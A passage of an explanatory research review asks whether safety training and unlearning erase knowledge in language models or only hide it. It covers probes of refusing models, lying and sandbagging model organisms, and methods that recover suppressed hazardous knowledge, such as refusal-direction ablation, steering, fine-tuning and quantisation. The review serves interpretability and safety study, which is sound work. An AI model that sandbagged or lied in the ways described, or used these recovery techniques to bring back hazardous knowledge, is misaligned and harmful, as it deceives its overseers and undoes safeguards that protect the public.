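The probes may have learned some patterns from their labels, for instance that richer countries get higher numbers. To check this, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes only on the vectors and answers of the base model, which doesn't refuse, and applied them unchanged to the chat model. On many questions, these probes predicted the chat model's jailbroken numbers about as well as probes trained on the chat model. The base-model probes often transferred poorly to questions about political figures and invented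 names.

This is good evidence against erasure for the questions where the probes transferred, because the information was still in the vectors after safety training, and in the same place. It doesn't show that the model computes the number while refusing, because nobody had asked for the number when the researchers recorded the vectors.

### Survey answers at the moment of refusal

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to read a model's answer while it was refusing to give one. They asked 26 models to answer 864 questions from two large opinion surveys as if they were people from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The surveys include 1.53 million human responses for comparison. The main results concern 29 sensitive questions on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious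 tolerance. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

Even in a refusal, the digits that would have answered the question still get scores. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues took its final scores for the first token of the reply, discarded everything except the valid answers, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They then calculated the average answer $\hat{y}$ and compared it with the average human answer $y$ in that country:

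$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4, and the model gives a 95% probability to "I", as in "I cannot answer". The digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 get 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 0.5%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, so the average answer is 2.7. If the human average is 3.0, the accuracy is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90.

On the sensitive questions, average accuracy was 0.718 when the models refused and 0.690 when they answered. Of the 23 models with some post-training, 19 showed this pattern. Zahraei and colleagues call it the alignment veto, meaning that a learned gate keeps the model from expressing an accurate answer it has formed.

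The reading is informative, because when models did answer, the highest-scoring digit matched their answer 92.5% of the time. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals contained an answer. Screening out such cases slightly widened the gap between refused and answered questions.

But this reading comes from the last layer, so it can't show whether an answer formed earlier and then weakened. It does show that the ranking of the digits reaches the output intact, even though the refusal scores higher. Readings for single questions are also too noisy to tell us much. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options for one model, accuracy on a typical question moved by 0.147, about five times the gap of 0.028 between refusing and answering. The shifts went in both directions, so they may largely cancel in the averages.

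The refused questions may simply be easier. Nearly every instruction-tuned model refused the questions about whether terrorism, violence or homosexuality is ever justifiable, which use a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). Egyptians' average answer on terrorism was 1.1, so a model that knows nothing about Egypt can pick "never" and score 0.99. In most models, the hidden answers fitted the named country only slightly better than other countries in the region, if at all, so much of the accuracy may come from general expectations rather than knowledge of that country.

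The gap was still 0.025 (p = 0.025) when refusals were compared with answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. But that comparison pools all the models, and models that refuse often may also contain more knowledge. When each model was analyzed separately, using a measure that compares whole distributions of answers, the refused answers were closer to the human data in 11 of 17 instruction-tuned models. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about 17% of the time.

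Zahraei and colleagues repeated the analysis on a wider set of 222 questions that three language models had rated as sensitive. The gap in average accuracy disappeared (p = 0.994), though the full distributions were still somewhat closer to the human data when the models refused. The researchers take this to mean that the veto covers only the narrow range of topics that safety training targets. It could equally mean that the original 29 questions were unusual in some other way.

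### Refusals across the stages of training

The OLMo-3 models allow a comparison between training stages. These are the figures for the 32-billion-parameter version on the sensitive questions:

| Stage | Refusal rate | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

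Between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, refusals nearly quadrupled and accuracy did not fall. The base model's refusal rate of 0.205 is probably mostly failure to produce a usable answer, since it had not yet learned to refuse. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the later stages act like a filter on the output and do little damage to what the model represents. But accuracy was measured only on the questions the model still answered, so it would look the same if training had erased only the knowledge behind the questions the model now refuses.

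Rewording the prompt gave the researchers some evidence about the refused questions. When they asked how an average person from the country would respond, instead of telling the model to imagine being that person, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. In examples the researchers chose, models gave accurate answers that they had refused to give in the first person. The remaining refusals were less accurate than the answers, the reverse of the original pattern. This is what one would expect if the new wording had turned the more accurate refusals into answers.

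Interventions inside the models gave less decisive results than the headline figures suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the strength of the refusal direction moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. But the test used only 20 questions at each strength, and the model refused just 15% of them without steering, so steering could remove only about three refusals. The rest of the range came from making the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. In Tulu-3-8B, ablating the refusal direction at layer 17 eliminated every refusal, but ablating a random direction there eliminated 88% of them.

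Another test on Tulu-3-8B used pairs of countries where the model answered a question about one country but refused the same question about the other. Patching vectors from the answered case into the refused one produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while patching in the opposite direction produced a refusal in only 7. The vectors from the answered case may have contained an answer, so the test shows that the refusal is easy to reverse, but not that the model had computed an answer in the refused case.

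Masking doesn't account for every failure on these questions. Zahraei and colleagues sorted the 29 questions into three groups: 11 that models often refused but answered fairly accurately when they did answer, 9 that they answered readily but badly, and 9 with no particular problem. Most of the second group were about gender equality, and on those the models seem to have the wrong answer rather than a hidden right one.

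The researchers think that suppression and partial erasure occur together. In seven safety-trained models, their probes could detect differences between countries in the early layers, but in the last few layers they scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average. The researchers suggest that training may have inverted the signal. The negative score is weak evidence for that, since it shows only that the probe failed. There was also no base model for comparison, so the failure may be unrelated to safety training.

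### Whether refusing requires the knowledge

A more basic objection to treating internal signs of harm as evidence of masking is that a model has to recognise that a request is dangerous to refuse it reliably. Recognising a request for a nerve agent is then part of the safety mechanism, not an unsafe computation that training failed to remove.

Adding the harm direction to Sarvam-30B made it refuse more, so the signal helps protect the model, and a model without it would probably be less safe. Zhao and colleagues built a safeguard from this signal that flags a request according to the cluster its vector falls into. In Qwen2, the safeguard correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. The signal also barely changed when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, so it could still be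 used to flag those requests after the models stopped refusing them.

Refusing a harmful request requires detecting that it is harmful, so a probe that detects harmfulness with 95% accuracy is no evidence that a disfavoured answer has survived. Information that the refusal doesn't need is better evidence. For example, refusing a question about a country's average IQ requires detecting the kind of question, but it doesn't require a number. The transferred probes of Shrivastava and Holtzman are therefore stronger evidence than any harm classifier, and the survey readings would be too if their accuracy proved specific to each country.

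The objection is stronger when a request is disguised. Someone might ask how to combine certain chemicals without naming the product, and the model would need some chemistry to identify it. Removing that knowledge could prevent the refusal as well as the answer. But identifying the product takes much less knowledge than giving the quantities, temperatures and order of steps. None of these studies measured how much of the detailed knowledge a refusal relies on. A future study could test this by removing the details from a model and checking whether it still refuses disguised requests as often as before.

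## Withholding that begins before the last layers

Chat models sometimes withhold an answer by giving a wrong one instead of refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*. They paired each of 129 two-option questions with a statement that the user intended to use the answer for harm. The model answered every question correctly without these statements, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% with them. The base model still scored 100% with them, so the effect must have appeared during post-training.

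If the model picked the right option every time and a late layer then reversed it, accuracy should have fallen close to zero. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes how neuropsychologists use the same logic to test patients. Someone who can't answer scores at chance, so a patient who scores far below chance must be accessing the right answer and avoiding it. Claude's accuracy was 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a model that reversed its correct answers on half of the questions would score about the same, so accuracy alone can't rule out a late reversal.

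Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The harmful statement might change which option the model represents as correct, or the model might select the right option and then reverse that choice in the late layers. The third possibility is that features involved in refusal stop the model's attention from fetching the right option.

### How a model picks an option

An attention head computes a *query* from the residual stream at the position it writes to, and a *key* at each position it could read. The dot product of the query with each key gives the attention score for that key's position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much the head reads from each position.

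Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split these scores into parts. They used sparse autoencoders to describe each residual vector as a sum of features $f$ (learned patterns), with strengths $a_i$ at the query position and $b_j$ at the key position. The score is then roughly a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,\big(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j\big)$$

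The head's matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which pairs increase attention and which reduce it. A leftover term contains whatever the features don't capture.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. A "correct answer" feature was active on the tokens of that option, and other features at the end of the prompt indicated that the model needed a multiple-choice answer. In a small group of attention heads, these two kinds of feature interact to increase attention to the correct option, and the heads copy its letter to the end of the prompt. Goel and colleagues call them answer selection heads. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the account by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to another option, which shifted the model's answer.

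### Testing the three explanations

Goel and colleagues compared the "correct answer" feature on the two options to see whether the harmful statement changed which one the model represented as correct. The statement weakened the feature overall, but it was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. They did not explain the other 7%.

This feature is an imperfect guide to what a model represents as true. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that listed the options before the question. A model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so an option's tokens couldn't mark it as correct. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of easy science questions correctly in this format, compared with 98.6% in the usual order, and the heads that contributed most were almost the same in both.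 Llama must therefore have another way of choosing, and Claude may too.

The answer selection heads' attention to the two options became similar, and they often attended slightly more to the wrong one. If a late layer had reversed the answer, these heads should still have attended more to the right option. The wrong letter had therefore often reached the end of the prompt before the last layers.

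Goel and colleagues traced the interference to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary text, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side of the answer selection heads, it reduces attention to harm-detecting features on the key side. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had no significant interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so it doesn't act on correctness itself.

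A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could make the model choose the wrong option. Suppose the right option normally has an attention score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 1. The harmful statement lowers the right option's score by 5 and the wrong one's by only 1.5, because the harm features are stronger on the right option. The right option now scores −1 and the wrong one −0.5, so the wrong option has the higher score.

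| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Attention on right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Harmful statement | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Statement present, refusal feature removed | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Statement present, wrong option marked as harmful (3 more points off) | −1 | −3.5 | 92% |
| Statement present, harm feature removed from right option | 4 | −0.5 | 99% |

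The experiments matched most of this pattern. Steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well. This is further evidence against a late reversal, because a late layer would still have reversed the answer after these heads had retrieved it. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%.

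But weakening the harm feature on the right option did not reliably help, although the simple account predicts it should. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm through several features across many layers, so that weakening one leaves the rest in place. They also found that parts of the residual stream that their features don't capture interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't worked out.

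The 93% result is better evidence that the knowledge remained in the model, because the refusal feature carries no information about which option is correct. The researchers had to know which option was wrong to mark it as harmful, so the 81% result supports their account of the mechanism but is weak evidence that the knowledge remained.

Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. It covers one model and one question format, and they don't know whether post-training created the refusal feature or repurposed an existing one. They found hints that the refusal feature affects other kinds of request. It also repels a feature for lists of medical symptoms, and Claude tends to refer users who list symptoms to a doctor instead of offering a diagnosis.

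### Why a lens could miss this

In this experiment, the model usually represents the right option as correct, but only at the position of that option. The option's letter often never reaches the last position, where the model produces its answer. A logit lens there would probably show two letters with similar scores, or the wrong letter rising, rather than the right letter rising and then dropping. Someone who looked only for that drop would conclude that the model wasn't masking anything.

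A lens applied to the option itself might not help either, because a judgement that an option is correct needn't correspond to any word. A probe there would have a better chance. This case falls between suppression and dormancy, because the model computes the judgement during the current pass but doesn't form the answer that depends on it.

### Models told to lie

When researchers instruct a model to lie, the change also begins well before the output. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) tested LLaMA-2-70b-chat on whether simple statements were true or false. Its accuracy was often above 95% under honest prompts and below 5% under the best lying prompts. A score below 5%, unlike Claude's 48.1%, requires the model to compute the correct answer and invert it.

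They trained probes to detect true statements in the honest runs and applied them to the lying runs. Up to about layer 23 of 80, many of these probes still worked, with accuracy of up to 90%. After that, accuracy fell as low as 10% for many of them, which means that they were reading the truth backwards. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 19–23 with those from the honest run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%, and replacing only 46 heads in those layers raised it to 83%. (The replacements may have carried the right answer with them, so the probes are better evidence that the lying model represented the truth.)

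Attention before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the scores for "True" and "False", so the inversion was over long before the model began to build its output. A logit lens would probably show only the false answer rising.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, found a similar inversion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At each layer, they computed the direction from false to true statements, once for honest prompts and once for lying prompts. The two directions were nearly parallel in the first layers, began to separate around layer 9, and ended up almost opposite. The same thing happened when the model played a salesperson and lied without being told to.

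The direction for left and right rotated in the same way when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's point of view, which involves no lying. So the rotation isn't a sign of deception, and may just be how models transform an answer to fit the task. Yang and colleagues add that their patching results don't establish that the rotation causes the lie, since a common cause could produce both.

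Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tested the same Llama model on open questions. When they told it to lie about the capital of Australia, the logit lens showed "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the chat-format markers before the reply. By blocking attention at different layers, they found that information about the question's subject reaches these markers at around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reaches them at layers 11–12. The result then passes to the last position at around layer 13. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to its ordinary error rate. Zeroing a head doesn't supply an answer, so the true answers came from the model's own weights. But the model may have computed them only because the instruction to lie no longer had any effect, so this doesn't show that it also computes the truth while lying.

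### Models made to underperform

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) produced it in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Some of the fine-tuned models answered science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password.

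For each layer, they computed the average difference between honest and sandbagging runs. This gave a direction $v$ and an average honest value $t$ along it. During a sandbagging run, they then reset the residual stream to that value at a single layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

The reset closed at least 70% of the gap between sandbagging and honest accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median was 96%. It uses the same $v$ and $t$ for every question at each layer, so it can't supply the correct letter. That makes it stronger evidence of surviving knowledge than patching from an honest run on the same question.

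The reset worked only at some layers. In one Llama-3-8B run, the signal to underperform built up most strongly at layer 15, and the model settled on an answer near layer 22. Resetting any one layer from 11 to 19 worked, but resetting a layer after the model had settled did not, because the wrong answer was already stored elsewhere in the residual stream. The signal to underperform therefore influences which answer the model selects, much as the refusal feature does in Claude.

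In a Qwen2.5-7B run, by contrast, the signal kept growing through layer 26 of 28, after the model had begun to settle on an answer near layer 24. Resetting one layer closed only 44% of the gap, while resetting every layer in the tested range closed 95%.

Tan and colleagues trained another set of models to change their internal vectors across a broad band of layers whenever the password was missing. The reset failed completely on these models, but they answered normally again when the researchers inserted the stored keys and values from a password into their attention. An auditor who tried only the reset might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

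Some evidence from larger models suggests that attention is involved. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) grouped attention heads whose outputs varied together across questions. In four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, the links within these groups weakened when a prompt gave the model a reason to answer wrongly. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads from the same layers, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The size of the recovery varied between models, and the method doesn't show at which layer the withholding begins.

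In most of these studies, withholding began in the early or middle layers, and a small share of the attention heads accounted for much of it. In Rana's forbidden-word experiment, by contrast, Qwen removed most of the word's probability in its last two layers. The task may explain part of the difference. Most of the studies here had the model judge a statement or choose from options in the prompt, so the heads could misdirect attention within the prompt, whereas Rana's model had to recall a word and not use it. Only the harm-pressure study examined withholding that came from a developer's ordinary post-training, so the results on lying and sandbagging show where a model can withhold an answer, but not where safety training usually makes it do so.

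## Unlearning: knowledge hidden or knowledge removed

Masking may be enough for a developer who only wants a model to refuse. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but researchers have mostly found masking in unlearned models too.

### Making a text less probable

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the texts in the forget set less probable. It lowers the logarithm of each text's probability, which has no lower limit, so training keeps changing the weights even after the texts have become very improbable, and this can wreck the model. Many developers therefore add a second term to the training objective to preserve performance on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference.

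*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) avoids the missing floor by borrowing half of DPO. It treats each forget text as a dispreferred response $l$ and leaves out the preferred one. With $r = p(l)/q(l)$, the text's probability relative to the original model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \operatorname{average}\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)$$

Each training step pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with a strength of $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the strength falls to 0.18 once a text has become ten billion times less probable. The forgetting is less thorough than it sounds, because a text of 100 tokens reaches that point when each token is about 21% less probable on average. The variant SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and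 corrects for text length.

Like the objectives of safety training, these losses score only outputs, so masking can satisfy them as well as erasure can.

### Scrambling the internal state

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the internal vectors instead. It has two terms, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, summarise as one that perturbs the representations of sensitive knowledge and one that keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original:

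$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \operatorname{average}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_\ell - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\operatorname{average}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{original}}\|^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual vector after a chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction fixed in advance, $c$ scales it, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The first term pushes the vector towards the same meaningless target at every token of text about, say, growing pathogens, while the second keeps it close to its original value on other text.

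To do both, the model has to tell the two kinds of text apart, so RMU trains it to detect the hazardous topic. The original implementation adjusts weights in only three neighbouring layers. All later layers keep their original weights and would presumably work as before if they received their original inputs. Their contribution to an answer is therefore dormant by design, and RMU could erase only knowledge stored in the three adjusted layers.

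### What a WMDP score measures

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with the score serving as a proxy for actual hazardous knowledge. The questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. For biology and cybersecurity, the benchmark also supplies texts to forget and texts to retain. Developers use these texts to make a model unlearn and then test it on the questions, so a method has to generalise from the texts to the questions.

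The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, and guessing scores 25%. Accuracy can fall to 25% without the model losing any knowledge, although lower accuracy is usually interpreted as stronger unlearning (*Unlearners Can Lie*, 2026). *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting Zephyr-7B's internal vectors while it ran lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The redirection changed no weights, so all of the knowledge was still in them.

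The letter format is also a problem because a model can choose the wrong letter and still rank the wording of the right answer first. Suppose C is the right option and an unlearned model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 40%, 20%, 25% and 15%, so it gets the question wrong. The same model might give the wording of answer C a probability of one in a million, and the wording of each other answer one in ten million. Unlearning may have lowered the probability of C's wording from one in a thousand, but the model still ranks it above the other answers.

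### Early signs of hiding

In 2023, Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested model editing, a related technique that changes selected weights to delete single facts. They edited facts out of GPT-J and then looked for them using several methods, including the logit lens. Traces of deleted answers were still readable in the intermediate layers, and the right answer appeared in a short list of candidates up to 38% of the time.

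Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning is fundamentally different from ordinary safety training, and recovered most of the supposedly unlearned capabilities in the models they studied. In one case, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples was enough to recover the knowledge. Those examples couldn't have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights. Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion by showing a model some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

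These results established that unlearned knowledge often comes back. They gave less information about what unlearning had done to the model in the meantime.

### Comparing models neuron by neuron

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked for the mechanism behind unlearning. They studied public checkpoints that had been unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP using various methods. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to see which neurons had changed and what those neurons were adding to the output. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

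The figures come from a Chinese press report on the work, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The test had 1,987 questions, and some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

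This is strong evidence that the letter scores overstated the forgetting, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge survived. Ranking four given answers requires only recognition, which is easier than producing an answer. Some questions can also be answered from their wording alone, and the original model would have got many of those right, so even a model never trained on cybersecurity might score above 25% on this selection. A good control would be a model pretrained on data with the topic filtered out, as in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*.

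### A disturbance that the topic sets off

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning lowered the scores. In one, text about cybersecurity acts like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input. Reading such text disrupts the model's internal computation, so it can no longer work out the answer. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the letter test work this way.

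For two of the methods tested, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's internal vectors in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. As with the sandbagging reset, a direction shared by every question can't supply the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the model, dormant in the sense used in earlier sections.

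The 32–47% figure also gives reason to doubt that the nine models that did not rank the right answer first on most questions had lost the knowledge. If the two figures use the same questions, the K-FADE and CUT models were among those nine, and they would have seemed to have lost the knowledge until the researchers removed the shift. The count of 14 is therefore better read as the minimum number of models that mask knowledge, not as evidence that the other nine erased it.

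RMU's loss function directly trains the model to produce almost exactly this kind of disturbance. Other methods may produce it without being explicitly designed to, because detecting the topic and disrupting whatever follows is an easy way to make the model fail questions across a whole field. The disruption also affects harmless use. Shankar and colleagues describe research in which words from the forget set behaved like backdoor triggers and degraded a model's responses to ordinary questions that happened to contain them.

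### Suppression near the output

The other mechanism is late suppression. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (which trains a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in), the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then drop near the output. Shone and Dunlap traced the drop to neurons that were active on every kind of text in the original model. Unlearning had made them 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times with TAR.

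Because such neurons are active on everything, they can't single out the right option to suppress, but they could still ruin the letter score. An enormous contribution to the residual stream raises the divisor in the final normalisation, which shrinks the differences between A, B, C and D. If that contribution slightly favours "A", the model picks "A" almost every time and scores about 25%. Small remaining differences can add up over the many tokens in an answer's wording, which may be why the right wording often still came first.

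Each of the unlearned models has about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the right answers rank first again. This looks very different from DPO's effect on toxicity, most of which came from tiny changes in thousands of neurons.

Those few dozen neurons are unlikely to have contained the answers. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to find out how many a model needs for a single fact. For 15 of 18 facts, 凤凰网 reports, they had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. When they interfered with the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez.

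The same experiments suggest why removing knowledge is hard. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in answers to questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove some hacking knowledge would also affect the model's answers about the Bible. A training method can better preserve performance on the retain set by leaving such neurons alone and adding a disturbance or a late block instead.

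### Several recovery tests on the same models

Different tests should reveal different kinds of masking, so applying several tests to one model is more informative than applying one. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, applies several tests to each of six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned the biology part of WMDP. The original model scored 73.2% on that part.

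The first test checked whether unlearning is a form of refusal. It worked properly on only one version, ILU-RMU, which combines RMU with an add-on meant to withstand later fine-tuning. Ablating the refusal direction lowered that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but had no measurable effect on its biology score, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. Refusal and unlearning were therefore separate barriers in this model.

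The second test ablated the average difference between the unlearned model's internal vectors and the original's on text from the forget set. The third fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In the table, IDK-AP is a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, and all figures are accuracy on the biology questions:

| Method | After unlearning | After ablating the difference | After fine-tuning on mathematics |
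|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% |
| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery | 54.1% |
| NPO with the ILU add-on | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery | 44.3% |

After fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contains no virology, the RMU model regained over 90% of what it had lost. The ILU add-on made RMU more resistant to fine-tuning but not to ablation, so the fine-tuning test alone would suggest that the add-on removed more than the ablation result supports.

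Two of the rows are weak evidence about hidden knowledge. The gradient-difference model scored 24.9% on MMLU before fine-tuning and 54.7% after. Unlearning had left it unable to answer questions on any subject, and fine-tuning restored its general ability. The NPO model wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. This is roughly what one would expect if NPO overdrives neurons that are active on all text, though Shone and Dunlap studied other checkpoints and another subject.

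The IDK-AP model recovered the least knowledge, so its training may have removed the most. But it scored 47.3% on MMLU, compared with 62.5% for RMU, so some of its loss of biology knowledge may be part of a wider loss of ability. It also refused no harmful requests, while the original model refused 98% of them.

Higher scores don't always mean that the knowledge has returned. The experimenter read a sample of the models' explanations for answers that changed after ablation. Only 40% of RMU's explanations and 47% of ILU-RMU's supported the right answer. The rest contradicted the chosen option, failed to support it or were incoherent. But even when these models had the right answer all along, their reasoning supported it only 60–63% of the time. Against that baseline, perhaps two-thirds to three-quarters of the changed answers look like real recovery, but this is a rough estimate because the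 samples were small.

### Asking for the same fact indirectly

Knowledge can also come out when the user changes the question and leaves the model alone. In an example that Qian and colleagues cite, an unlearned model can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. (A continent is easier to guess, of course.) They built indirect questions of six kinds from facts that the models had unlearned, and measured forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that was lost:

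$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as percentages. The "task vector" method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights.

| Method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Reasoning back from a denial | Elimination of alternatives |
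|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 33.3 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 26.8 | 31.4 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 81.3 |

NPO removed about 72% of the accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that reason back from a denial, so testing only direct questions would have greatly overstated how thorough it was. The hardest kind of question varied by method. The ranking of the methods also changed with the model. On direct questions, gradient ascent scored 72.0 on Llama, 29.3 on Qwen3-14B and 17.6 on Qwen3-32B, so a claim that one method removes more than another may hold only for the model tested.

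Qian and colleagues also measured how much unlearned knowledge came back after three interventions that supply no new facts: sampling many replies instead of taking the most probable one, repeating the key words of a question, and quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights. They found the knowledge highly vulnerable to recovery by these methods, often more so when questions were indirect.

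Quantisation is the most revealing of the three. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.418 and the compressed format stores only multiples of 0.05, both values round to 0.40 and the change disappears. Rounding can't add knowledge, so an answer that returns after quantisation was still in the weights after unlearning, masked by changes small enough for rounding to erase.

Microsoft Research published a similar result in November 2026. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post by Ayush Gupta and colleagues, describes models that passed standard tests of forgetting but revealed supposedly forgotten information when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3% of tests, so typical recovery was lower.

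### Where the weights changed

If unlearning removed a specific body of knowledge, it should change how the model processes that subject much more than how it processes neighbouring ones. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this for 12 methods and four models. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error $\mathcal{L}$ on a set of texts is to that weight:

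$$F_i = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They then compared these sensitivities before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia. They sorted the results into four classes, depending on whether the sensitivities barely changed, changed most on the forget set, changed at least as much on the same-field text as on the forget set, or changed nearly as much on the Wikipedia text as on the forget set.

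Five of the methods gave these results on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is perplexity relative to the original model, measured on the forget set. Perplexity is how badly the model predicts the text.

| Method | Change on forget set | Change on neighbouring text | Change on general text | Perplexity on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 1.0 times |
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | 1.0 times |
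| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | 1.1 times |
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | About 10,000 times |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | Not compared here |

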